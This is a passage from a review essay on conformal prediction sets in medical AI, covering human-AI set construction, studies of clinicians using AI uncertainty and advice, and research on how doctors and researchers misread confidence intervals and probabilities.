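Hullman and colleagues observe that organisations often keep a person in the loop because people can adapt when conditions change. A strict system removes this flexibility when it is most needed. Apart from empty sets, people's accuracy with a strict system can't exceed its coverage, so people who are right 76% of the time alone will do worse with one if coverage falls below 76%. The kidney disease models described earlier covered only 21% to 25% of patients from another data set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume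 that new cases resemble the calibration cases and leave shifts to future work. For a service whose patients may change, their results support a strict system only alongside regular checks of coverage on newly confirmed diagnoses.

### Letting the expert propose answers first

The framework in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* can use the expert's private information because it starts from the expert's own list of plausible answers. The system then drops listed answers that the model rates very unlikely and adds unlisted ones that it rates likely. The paper proves that the smallest sets meeting its requirements use two cut-offs on the answer's probability, one for answers on the expert's list and one for the rest.

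The model gave the photograph naevus 55%, melanoma 25%, benign keratosis 15% and basal cell carcinoma 5%. Suppose the doctor lists melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and the cut-off is 2% for listed diagnoses and 30% for the rest. Both listed diagnoses stay in the set, naevus enters because its probability is above 30%, and keratosis stays out. Basal cell carcinoma, which the ordinary 90% set omitted, is now available because the doctor had reason to suspect it.

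The designer sets a limit on how often the system may drop a right answer the expert had listed, and a minimum for how often it must add a right answer the expert had missed. The procedure computes one cut-off from past cases where the expert listed the right answer and the other from cases where the expert missed it, so it needs records of experts' lists as well as the true answers. An online version adjusts the cut-offs after each case, which helps if doctors change how they write their lists once they know the system will edit them.

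The researchers tested the method on artificial patient records with known diagnoses, using two OpenAI language models that newer models have since surpassed. In place of a doctor, they used a rule-based program's list of the two most likely diagnoses.

| Source of the set | Coverage | Average number of diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated doctor | 87% | 1.95 |
| GPT-4o alone | 90% | 9.12 |
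| Simulated doctor and GPT-4o | 93% | 3.14 |
| GPT-5 alone | 93% | 1.95 |
| Simulated doctor and GPT-5 | 93% | 1.65 |

The joint sets were shorter than the model's own sets at equal or higher coverage, and the doctor's list helped the weaker model far more. On the noisiest photographs, where the starting lists came from real people's answers, joint sets raised coverage from 80% to 90% and cut the average length from 2 labels to 1.5. The tests measured only coverage and length, and nobody made a decision with the joint sets. The harm limit is also narrower than the one for strict systems, because it protects the answers on the expert's list and not the expert's final choice. A diagnosis that the model added could still mislead a doctor who would have chosen correctly alone.

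## Studies of clinicians using AI uncertainty

Almost all the people in the experiments so far were members of the public, naming everyday objects, emotions and occupations. Doctors have training the public lacks and often know things about a patient that the model does not, but research on conformal prediction in medicine has largely left them out. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) reviews 14 papers, found in an April 2021 search, that applied the method to clinical problems such as dementia, stroke and breast cancer. Most of the research teams had no input from practising clinicians. The search excluded image analysis, so it missed any work on photographs like those the telehealth doctor receives.

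One of the 14 papers used the records of 6,387 patients admitted to hospital with severe abdominal pain, which could have any of nine causes. Harris Papadopoulos, who helped develop split conformal prediction, and his colleagues built a table from these data to show clinicians how reliable each prediction was. Vazquez and Facelli note that the team reported no later study of whether the table was useful in a clinic.

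Since that review, only one published experiment appears to have compared prediction sets with single answers among doctors, and it used a simulated system. No published trial appears to have given conformal sets to doctors treating real patients. Most of this section therefore covers studies of other kinds of AI advice, which are less directly relevant to prediction sets.

### Cardiologists with a simulated system

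In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses. The suggestions appeared to come from a working AI system, but the researchers controlled them, a design known as a Wizard-of-Oz study.

The cardiologists who had prediction sets were significantly more accurate. The gain was clearest in complex cases (Cohen's *d* of 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (0.67). Written explanations specific to the case raised accuracy further (0.62). By comparison, members of the public gained 0.4 to 0.7 from conformal sets over lists of three labels.

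These estimates are imprecise because the study included 62 people. If the groups were of equal size and the figure for complex cases is the standardized difference between their averages, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a *d* of 1. The figure for less experienced cardiologists is based on even fewer people.

Simulating the system separates the effect of the display from the quality of a particular model, but it also lets the researchers decide how often the sets contain the correct diagnosis and which other diagnoses appear. Sets from a real calibration sometimes omit the correct diagnosis, and Hagos and colleagues found that they often include labels no expert would choose. Cardiologists might gain less from these sets.

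### Ruling out and ruling in

Researchers who interviewed clinicians for a 2022 paper on conformal prediction identified two uses for prediction sets. A clinician could rule out a dangerous condition because the set omits it, or identify a patient who should stay in hospital. Each use depends on its own error rate, and average coverage does not control either rate.

How safely a doctor can rule out a dangerous condition depends on how often the prediction sets omit it for patients who have it. Suppose the telehealth service sees 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have melanoma, and the doctor treats melanoma as ruled out whenever the set doesn't include it. The sets omit melanoma for half of the patients who don't have it.

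| Share of melanomas the sets miss | Patients with melanoma ruled out | Other patients ruled out | Risk of melanoma after ruling out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 80 | 4,900 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 20 | 4,900 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2 | 4,900 | 0.04% |

All three rows are compatible with 90% average coverage because only 2% of the patients have melanoma. With the losses used earlier, referral was worthwhile above a 1% risk, so a doctor who relied on the sets in the first row would send home patients who should see a specialist. In the second row, each patient's risk is low enough to justify sending them home, mainly because melanoma was rare to begin with, but the service still misses one melanoma in ten. To miss fewer, the service would have to loosen the threshold, and the sets would then rule out melanoma for fewer of the patients who don't have it.

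Class-conditional calibration can set the miss rate for melanoma directly, but confirming a low rate takes many melanomas. If the true miss rate were 1%, a sample of 299 melanomas would contain no misses about 5% of the time. A service that wants 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% therefore needs at least 299 melanomas without a miss, or 59 for a 5% limit. (The earlier minimum of 99 photographs was for a weaker guarantee, which averages over calibration samples.) Checking several claims at once, such as one for each age group, raises the requirement. With ten claims and a standard correction, each needs 528 melanomas without a miss to confirm the 1% limit.

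The number of severe cases needed is a practical obstacle. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a conformal method for limiting severe errors and tests it on three kinds of medical image. The evidence supported an overall 5% limit for COVID-19 and the ISIC skin images. It did not support a 1% limit in any of the three settings, because even with no severe errors, that limit would have required more severe cases than the data contained.

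The share of lung nodules a system misses depends on whose annotations are used to define a nodule. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) describes a system that guarantees sensitivity, the share of real nodules it marks, instead of average coverage. For nodules that at least three radiologists had annotated, it reached a sensitivity of 91.35%, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. It could not efficiently detect nodules that only one radiologist had annotated. A radiologist who used it to rule out nodules would miss about one in twelve of the agreed ones and an unknown number of the disputed ones, some of which may not be nodules.

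Whether prediction sets can reliably rule in a serious condition depends on how often they are wrong for harmless cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need to stay in hospital, and the doctor admits anyone whose set contains only serious conditions. A patient with a harmless condition would be admitted only if the set left out the correct diagnosis. With 90% coverage among the 900 harmless cases, this could happen to as many as 90 people. If 60 of the 100 serious cases are also admitted, 90 of the 150 admissions would be unnecessary. To keep unnecessary admissions below 10% of the total, no more than six harmless cases could be admitted, or about 0.7% of the 900. StratCP, the Harvard method described earlier, directly limits the share of errors among the selected patients, so it doesn't need this calculation.

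Both uses also change which cases a doctor sees. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this for breast cancer screening, using results from 12 radiologists and a commercial AI system, Transpara. The researchers calculated what would happen if the AI settled the clearest scans and a radiologist of about median accuracy read the rest. In one version, the AI would have sent 45% of the women without cancer to the radiologist and ruled out cancer in the rest of them.

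In every version, the combination did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone, because this AI was much more accurate than the radiologist. If the two were more evenly matched, the combination could beat both. But these results were calculated from separate readings, and no radiologist worked with the system, so they can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy scans.

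### When the model leaves the decision to the clinician

Systems that pass uncertain cases to a doctor usually rely on the assumption that the doctor will decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine.

The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each calls for a different drug. An AI model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. Each clinician first treated three cases without the model and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one prediction was potentially harmful, usually because it was wrong. The researchers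 showed 125 clinicians every prediction. For the other 134, they replaced the potentially harmful predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

For conditions with potentially harmful AI predictions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions reversed part of this drop but changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Those who saw the message instead left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

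The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a weak sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it could mean either answer and that they should make their own assessment. Order could also explain some of the difference, because the cases without AI always came first. The selection mechanism was better than a real one would be, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. They also hid some correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were right.

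A conformal prediction set that contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" leaves the decision to the clinician, as does a message that the model has deferred. The set might make undertreatment less likely because it displays both possibilities, but nobody appears to have compared the effects of the set and the message. Until someone does, estimates of what a hospital would gain by passing uncertain cases to doctors should allow for the possibility that doctors treat those cases differently.

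### Radiologists and the model's probabilities

According to decision theory, a calibrated probability is at least as useful as a set computed from it. But to benefit from that probability, a doctor has to combine it with their own reading of the case, and radiologists seem to do this badly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, reports a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz of how professional radiologists combine their own information with AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

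The main departure from Bayesian reasoning was automation neglect, which means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, before seeing the model's prediction. If the prediction is nine times as likely for patients with pneumonia as for those without it, regardless of what the radiologist has seen, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine and the probability becomes 50%. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight (on the usual logarithmic scale) multiplies the odds by three and ends up at 25%. If treatment is worthwhile above 30%, that radiologist leaves the patient untreated even though the combined evidence favours treatment.

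Radiologists are sometimes right to give the model less than full weight. They look at the same X-ray as the model, so both may be reacting to the same shadow, and multiplying the odds by nine would then count that shadow twice. The right weight depends on how much the two judgements overlap, which a radiologist can hardly know without records of past cases. Byun and Wilder studied this same lack of information in theory.

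*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also reanalyzes the radiologists' data and finds suggestive evidence that they share some habits with the participants in the paper's own experiment, so the problem does not seem specific to radiology. The problem weakens the practical argument for showing probabilities, but it does not favor sets, because a doctor also has to decide how much weight to give a set.

Radiologists in ordinary practice often disagree with an AI system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 389 radiologists who read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, before and after the introduction of an AI system. They agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive findings and 97.2% of its negative ones, but these rates alone don't show who was right. The radiologists' average rate of diagnosing an embolism rose from 10.5% before the AI to 12.1% with it. Part of the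 increase may be due to a change in which radiologists read the scans, because the sample included 309 radiologists in the earlier period and only 187 in the later one.

### Lists of treatments

Doctors also get lists of suggested treatments, which look like prediction sets. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) describes a trial led by Gemma Altinger of the University of Sydney and published in JAMA Network Open. In the trial, 402 primary care physicians in the United States read two scenarios, one about referring a patient with hip osteoarthritis for surgery and one about prescribing opioids for back pain. They could continue with the current plan or switch to an alternative suggested in the electronic health record.

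Physicians who saw one alternative switched 44% of the time, and those who saw two or more switched 62% of the time. Three or four alternatives worked no better than two. This trial found no sign that more choice makes doctors stick with the current plan, although a widely cited 1995 study had suggested that it may.

The higher figure may simply reflect that physicians had more ways to succeed. All the alternatives were appropriate, so choosing any of them counted as a better decision. If each of two alternatives appealed to 44% of physicians, independently of the other, 69% would like at least one, slightly more than the observed 62%.

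A list like this isn't a conformal prediction set. It hasn't been calibrated, and coverage also requires a question with one correct answer, such as which disease a patient has. Several treatments can be suitable for the same hip, and nobody finds out how the patient would have done on the treatments they didn't get, so the share of lists that contain the true answer has no clear meaning. Zheng and Jin's method for treatment decisions avoids this problem by predicting the outcomes of each action.

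A physician in this trial could safely pick anything on the list, whereas in a conformal set with three diagnoses, at least two are normally wrong. The researchers also chose how many alternatives to show, so a longer list did not indicate a harder case.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when AI suggestions for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are poor. The study randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians in the United States to see either the one treatment that the model associated with the lowest risk of death, the two or three treatments with the lowest risk, or one to three treatments to avoid.

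Each physician treated four to six complicated cases, choosing among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They made one decision in each series without advice. Five sepsis specialists had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice |
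| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between physicians shown the recommended treatment and those shown the options to avoid. None of the three groups did significantly better than physicians without advice, although the group given a single recommendation came close. Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians in this group did much better than they would have by always following the recommendation. The fairer comparison is with unaided physicians, who were right 47% of the time.

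A single poor recommendation may still have helped physicians because they often picked a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different number of drugs, and these treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. Physicians who saw several options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without advice, and were about as likely to do so when the options were poor. One participant complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

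This complaint would apply equally to a conformal set with two conflicting diagnoses and no probabilities. Conflicting options also seem to be a warning sign. Using the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that following the model would have led to better results overall than the clinicians' original decisions, but not in cases where the model rated widely differing treatments as plausible. They suggest that a system should flag complex cases and show the most direct advice first, with further options for physicians who want them.

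Cardiologists did better with sets than with a single diagnosis, and primary care physicians did better with several alternatives than with one. Critical care physicians did no better with several options and perhaps did worse. The quality of the lists is a likely reason for the difference. Every alternative in the primary care trial was a good one, while following the sepsis lists given to critical care physicians would have led to an optimal decision less than a third of the time. The researchers in the cardiology study could choose what their sets contained. The tasks also differed, since the cardiologists had to make a diagnosis and the other two groups had to choose a treatment. None of the three studies used sets from a working conformal procedure, so they don't show whether such sets would help clinicians.

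### Uncertainty scores, explanations and small samples

A simpler way to convey uncertainty is to put a score next to the model's prediction. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) developed a score that also shows which features of a case make the model uncertain. They tested it with five medical experts, who classified blood cells from images. Each expert answered nine questions: three with a correct prediction and a low uncertainty score, three with a wrong prediction and a high score, and three with a wrong prediction and a low score.

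The experts saw each prediction with its uncertainty score and said how far they agreed with it. They agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses (40%). Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent people from relying too much on a model. The experts then saw the explanation of the uncertainty, which generally raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with a high score. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with a low score.

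The 40% figure is very uncertain. If the 30 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%, but they came from five people looking at the same six images, so the real range is wider. A larger problem is that no expert judged the images without a score, so the scores may have prevented many errors or none. In half of the 30 responses, the score was misleadingly low, so some of the agreement was a reasonable reaction to bad information.

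*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* gives an idea of the sample size needed to measure how a change in AI support affects doctors' accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma first with plain AI support and then with explanations added. Their average accuracy, counting sensitivity and specificity equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The effect was small (*d* = 0.29) but statistically significant. A study with only five dermatologists would detect an effect of that size less than one time in ten. A study that small can show that a display confuses people or that experts interpret it in an unexpected way, but it can't estimate how often doctors will make a mistake.

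*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 272 participants saw one or more of five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Information about how the system had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not help. Participants who decided better did not report understanding the system better.

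The paper makes recommendations for physicians, but its abstract calls the 272 people only "participants", so the study shouldn't count as evidence about doctors. If the researchers divided them equally, each version had about 54 people. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so this one could have missed a small benefit from stating overall accuracy.

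The finding is still relevant to conformal prediction, because marginal coverage is also a single figure for a system's overall performance. A telehealth service could instead tell the doctor how often its sets had contained the right diagnosis for similar photographs, but it would need many such photographs. With only 25 and a true coverage rate of 90%, the observed rate could be 12 points too low by chance, and the doctor might distrust a set without good reason.

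## How doctors, researchers and patients read probabilities and intervals

Medical journals often report results with a 95% confidence interval, so doctors were reading statements much like "90% coverage" long before conformal prediction reached medicine. Both percentages describe how often a procedure succeeds over many uses. Researchers have tested for decades how people read confidence intervals, and their results are probably the best guide to how doctors and patients would read a coverage guarantee. Applying these results to conformal prediction is still an inference, because nobody in the studies below saw a conformal set.

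### Six false statements about one interval

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, such as the average effect of a drug. Each new sample gives a different interval, and the method for calculating a 95% interval captures the fixed true value in 95% of repeated samples.

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested whether people in Dutch psychology departments could interpret a confidence interval correctly. They gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students who had, and 120 researchers, two of whom they later excluded. A fictional professor reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and respondents marked six statements about it true or false. All six were false, and the instructions warned that this was possible.

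| Statement | First-year students who accepted it | Master's students | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true mean has at least a 95% probability of being above 0 | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The probability that the true mean is 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The interval has a 95% probability of containing the true mean | 58% | 50% | 59% |
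| We can be 95% confident the interval contains the true mean | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

On average, researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements and first-year students accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the others.

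### The dispute over the questions

Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that some of the statements are reasonable in ordinary language. A person who says they are "95% confident" in an interval may only mean that it came from a method that is right 95% of the time, and that they have no other basis for judging it. Some statistics textbooks have used the same phrase.

Another criticism, from a Spanish team that repeated the survey, is that the original questionnaire had no true statements and no "don't know" option. A student who had never heard of confidence intervals had to guess, and every "true" counted as a misreading. The Spanish team added two statements that it considered correct, but other statisticians dispute those too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) discuss the team's criticism in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a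 review of 55 studies.

In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to Miller and Ulrich, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) argue that the meaning of "probability" is not the only source of confusion. The chance that a particular woman will die of cancer depends on whether we count her among all women, people of her ethnicity or people in her profession. Each group gives a different figure, and the narrowest group contains only her. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it also affects intervals. Among standard 95% intervals for a mean, the wide ones contain the true value more than 95% of the time and the narrow ones less. Anyone who can see an interval's width therefore has more than the 95% figure to go on when judging whether it contains the true value.

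Morey and colleagues also checked whether people's answers were consistent. Anyone who thinks the mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4 must also think it has at least a 95% probability of being above 0. Of the non-students who accepted the first statement, only 51% accepted the second.

The reply is convincing about what an interval means, but it partly supports the critics on what the survey measured. Respondents' answers were inconsistent and close to chance, which suggests that many had no settled idea of a confidence interval, rather than a firm wrong one. "We can be 95% confident" is also a weak test of understanding, since respondents may have learned the phrase from a textbook. Still, people who publish research did not reliably know what the 95% refers to.

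### What doctors answer

Schober, Bossers and colleagues (2017), in *What Do Anesthesiologists Know about p Values, Confidence Intervals, and Correlations*, questioned 65 people at a European anaesthesia congress, nearly all of them anaesthetists. They asked them to choose the definition of a 95% confidence interval from four options, one of which was right. Of these people, 28% chose the right one, about as many as guessing would produce. The most common answer, chosen by 35%, was that the interval has a 0.95 probability of containing the true value. Two thirds of the respondents had written or co-written papers that reported statistics. The percentages are rough because the researchers approached whoever was passing, and the researchers suspect that people interested in research were over-represented.

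Other surveys of health professionals give similar or worse results. In the American studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, between 12% and 46% of medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing teachers answered questions about confidence intervals correctly. *Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination* reports a figure of 9.1%, though it suggests that confusing wording may explain some of the errors. In one Greek survey of hospital residents, the question writers themselves made the usual mistake, marking as the best answer that there was a 95% likelihood of the true value lying in the interval.

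Lytsy and colleagues found about 12 studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, with over 5,700 participants. They judged the questions and groups too varied to combine the results into one error rate. Misreading was common in every population tested, and more senior people did not consistently do better. It is still uncertain how common misreading is among doctors, because the results depend heavily on how a question is worded.

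### The same mistake with a conformal set

Hullman and colleagues point out that people make a similar error when they apply a coverage guarantee to one particular set. A doctor who sees {naevus, melanoma} and thinks "there is a 90% chance that this set is right" is reasoning like the anaesthetists who chose 0.95.

A drug's true average effect is a single fixed number, so the theory behind confidence intervals doesn't assign it a probability. But patients come from a population, so the doctor can sensibly ask how often sets like this one are right. As explained earlier, the answer doesn't have to be 90%.

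Miller and Ulrich's defence fails here because it requires the reader to have no other basis for judging the interval. The doctor can see the patient's age, the quality of the photograph and the length of the set. Wide confidence intervals for a mean contain it more often than narrow ones, but long conformal sets may contain the correct label less often than short ones, as in the ImageNet test described earlier. A doctor who applied 90% to every set would then trust long sets too much and, if the model could tell easy cases from hard ones, short sets too little.

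### Error bars and sharp cut-offs

Graphs usually show intervals as error bars, lines extending from an average. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. The 473 who took part moved the averages until they judged the difference just statistically significant.

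Whether error bars overlap when two averages are just far enough apart to differ significantly depends on what the bars represent. Suppose each average has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 1 point, and the two groups contain different people. The difference becomes significant at about 2.8 points. Bars for 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 points each way, so they still overlap by about 1.1 points. Bars for standard errors extend 1 point each way, which leaves a gap of about 0.8. Neither the overlap nor the gap is a valid guide if both averages come from the same people measured twice. Many respondents did not adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar or consider whether the groups were independent.

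*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. In that review, 49% of error bars represented standard errors, 42% represented standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual results, and 5% had no explanation. A conformal interval drawn in the same style would add another meaning to a symbol that already confuses researchers.

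Readers also tend to turn a range into a verdict. In two studies that Lytsy and colleagues describe, Blakeley McShane and colleagues gave published researchers summaries of the same data with different *p*-values, which measure how surprising data would be if there were no effect. The researchers' conclusions changed when the *p*-value crossed the usual cut-off for significance, even when the question was only about the people in the study. (Lytsy and colleagues think some of these answers were defensible, because the question could also be read as one about cause and effect.)

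A conformal set has a cut-off of this kind. In the skin service with 19 calibration photographs, the set includes melanoma at a probability of 18.1% and leaves it out at 17.9%. If doctors treat this cut-off as researchers treat the threshold for significance, they will consider melanoma possible in one patient and ruled out in another, although the model gave the two almost the same probability. Doctors who see only a list of diagnoses, without probabilities, can't tell how close the two cases were.

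Intervals can reduce some all-or-nothing thinking. Fiona Fidler found that 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. Another comparison, reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, found fewer errors overall with intervals but sharper jumps in confidence around the cut-off. So a set with two diagnoses may keep a doctor from settling on one too early, but the doctor may still dismiss diagnoses outside the set.

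### Precise averages and variable people

A confidence interval for an average can be very narrow even when individual results vary widely, because a larger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise without making people more alike. Hofman and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with members of the public to test whether readers confuse the precision of the average with the spread of individual results.

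Participants imagined a boulder-sliding contest in which the longest slide won 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, while their equally skilled opponent used a standard one that averaged 100 metres. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres for both boulders, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, each about 2 metres wide because they came from 1,000 slides. The others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover individual slides and were about 60 metres wide.

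The first experiment had 2,351 participants, 1,743 of whom passed an attention check. When the caption matched the graph, the group shown confidence intervals put the chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average, and the group shown prediction intervals put it at 67%. The confidence-interval group offered 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder and the prediction-interval group offered 50, although its expected benefit was 17.5. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the offers were closer, at 72 and 54.

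The second experiment added a larger effect, for which the true chance of winning was 76%. People's average estimate should have been 19 percentage points higher for the large effect than for the small one. It was only 3 points higher with confidence intervals and 10 points higher with prediction intervals. With prediction intervals, people's estimates for the large effect were about right. An animation that showed one pair of random slides after another worked about as well as prediction intervals. Stretching the axis of the confidence-interval graph to show the range of individual slides helped less.

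The participants were not patients, and their health was not at stake, but the same problem arises in medicine whenever a large trial measures a small average benefit precisely. A patient who sees a narrow interval around an average drop of 4 points in blood pressure may feel almost certain to benefit, even if individual changes vary by 15 points in either direction.

A conformal interval for a number covers an individual outcome, like the wide bars in the experiment, so on this evidence it should mislead patients less than an interval around an average. A service could still mislead them by advertising how precisely it has measured its coverage. If it says "Our sets are right 90.1% of the time, give or take half a point", a reader could mistake this precise average for near-certainty about a single patient.

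### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage studied a different error, in which people confuse the chance that someone with a disease tests positive with the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Suppose 1% of the women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly gives a positive result to 9% of women without cancer. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

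Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists this question and offered them four answers: 90%, 81%, 10% and 1%. Only 21% chose the right one, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing (*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, 2007).

Counting people makes the answer easier to see:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive.
- Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive.
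- So 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer, or about 9%.

Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies. They help because they all come from the same 1,000 women, so they already reflect how rare cancer is. Writing "90 out of 100 women with cancer" and "9 out of 100 without" also uses whole numbers, but it leaves out that women without cancer outnumber those with it 99 to 1.

After the gynaecologists were trained to convert percentages into natural frequencies, 87% chose the right answer. There was no untrained group for comparison, and the test came straight after the lesson. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's 1998 study of 48 doctors, *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, is a better test of the format itself. Without any training, the doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies.

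Later research has also found that natural frequencies help, but with lower success rates. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

Doctors could make the screening error with conformal sets too. Suppose the skin service calibrates melanoma separately and promises that its sets include melanoma for 90% of the patients who have it. A doctor who sees melanoma in a set might conclude that the patient has a 90% chance of melanoma. If melanoma were as rare as cancer in the screening example, and the sets wrongly included it for 9% of other patients, melanoma would appear in 98 of every 1,000 sets, and 9 of those 98 patients would have it.

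### Writing the coverage guarantee as a frequency

In the 2024 trial with three labelling tasks, participants read on screen that there was a 92% probability that the answer was in the set. A telehealth service could instead write: "Out of every 1,000 patients like those we tested, we expect at least 900 to get a list that includes their diagnosis and up to 100 to get a list that leaves it out."

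This wording makes clear that the 90% describes lists across many patients, not the particular list on the screen. It also states how many patients' lists will miss the correct answer, which a doctor could easily overlook in "90% coverage", and specifies which population the guarantee applies to.

The evidence for natural frequencies does not show that the new wording would work, though. Natural frequencies help people by removing a calculation, and the coverage guarantee involves no calculation. Hofman and colleagues cite other research, closer to this case, in which frequencies improved people's judgements of health risks and of probabilities in graphs. No published experiment appears to have compared the two wordings of a conformal guarantee.

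Rewording the guarantee also can't add information that it lacks. The doctor still doesn't know whether this patient is one of the 900 or one of the 100, and the 900 still depends on new patients resembling the calibration cases and on which cases happened to be drawn for calibration. Even researchers tend to underestimate how much results vary from one sample to the next. *Subjective p Intervals* surveyed authors in psychology, medicine and statistics, asking for a range with an 80% chance of containing the *p*-value from a repeat of an experiment. The 360 who replied gave ranges that would have contained it only 40% to 50% of the time, though just 7% of those invited took part.

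A more useful statement would count only the patients whose sets look like the one on the screen. Suppose the service has records like these:

| Diagnoses in the set | Patients | Sets that included the right diagnosis | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Two | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Three or more | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A doctor looking at {naevus, melanoma} could then see that 255 of the last 300 two-diagnosis sets contained the correct diagnosis. That is still an average over very different patients, but it is more relevant to the doctor than the overall rate of 900 out of 1,000. Reporting a separate rate for each set size also requires more data. The 75% in the third row comes from only 100 patients, so the true rate could be about 8 points higher or lower.

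Better information doesn't always prevent misreading. *Not a panacea*, a study of medical students, tested whether adding descriptive statistics and effect sizes to research abstracts would reduce misconceptions about *p*-values. The additions helped for one of three medical topics, where students accepted about 0.7 fewer false statements out of six. The study found no systematic difference for the other two.

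### When patients see a range around their own risk

The review by Lytsy and colleagues excluded studies of laypeople, so it provides no evidence on how patients read intervals. Research on patients has instead examined how they feel when they learn that an expert's estimate of their own risk is uncertain.

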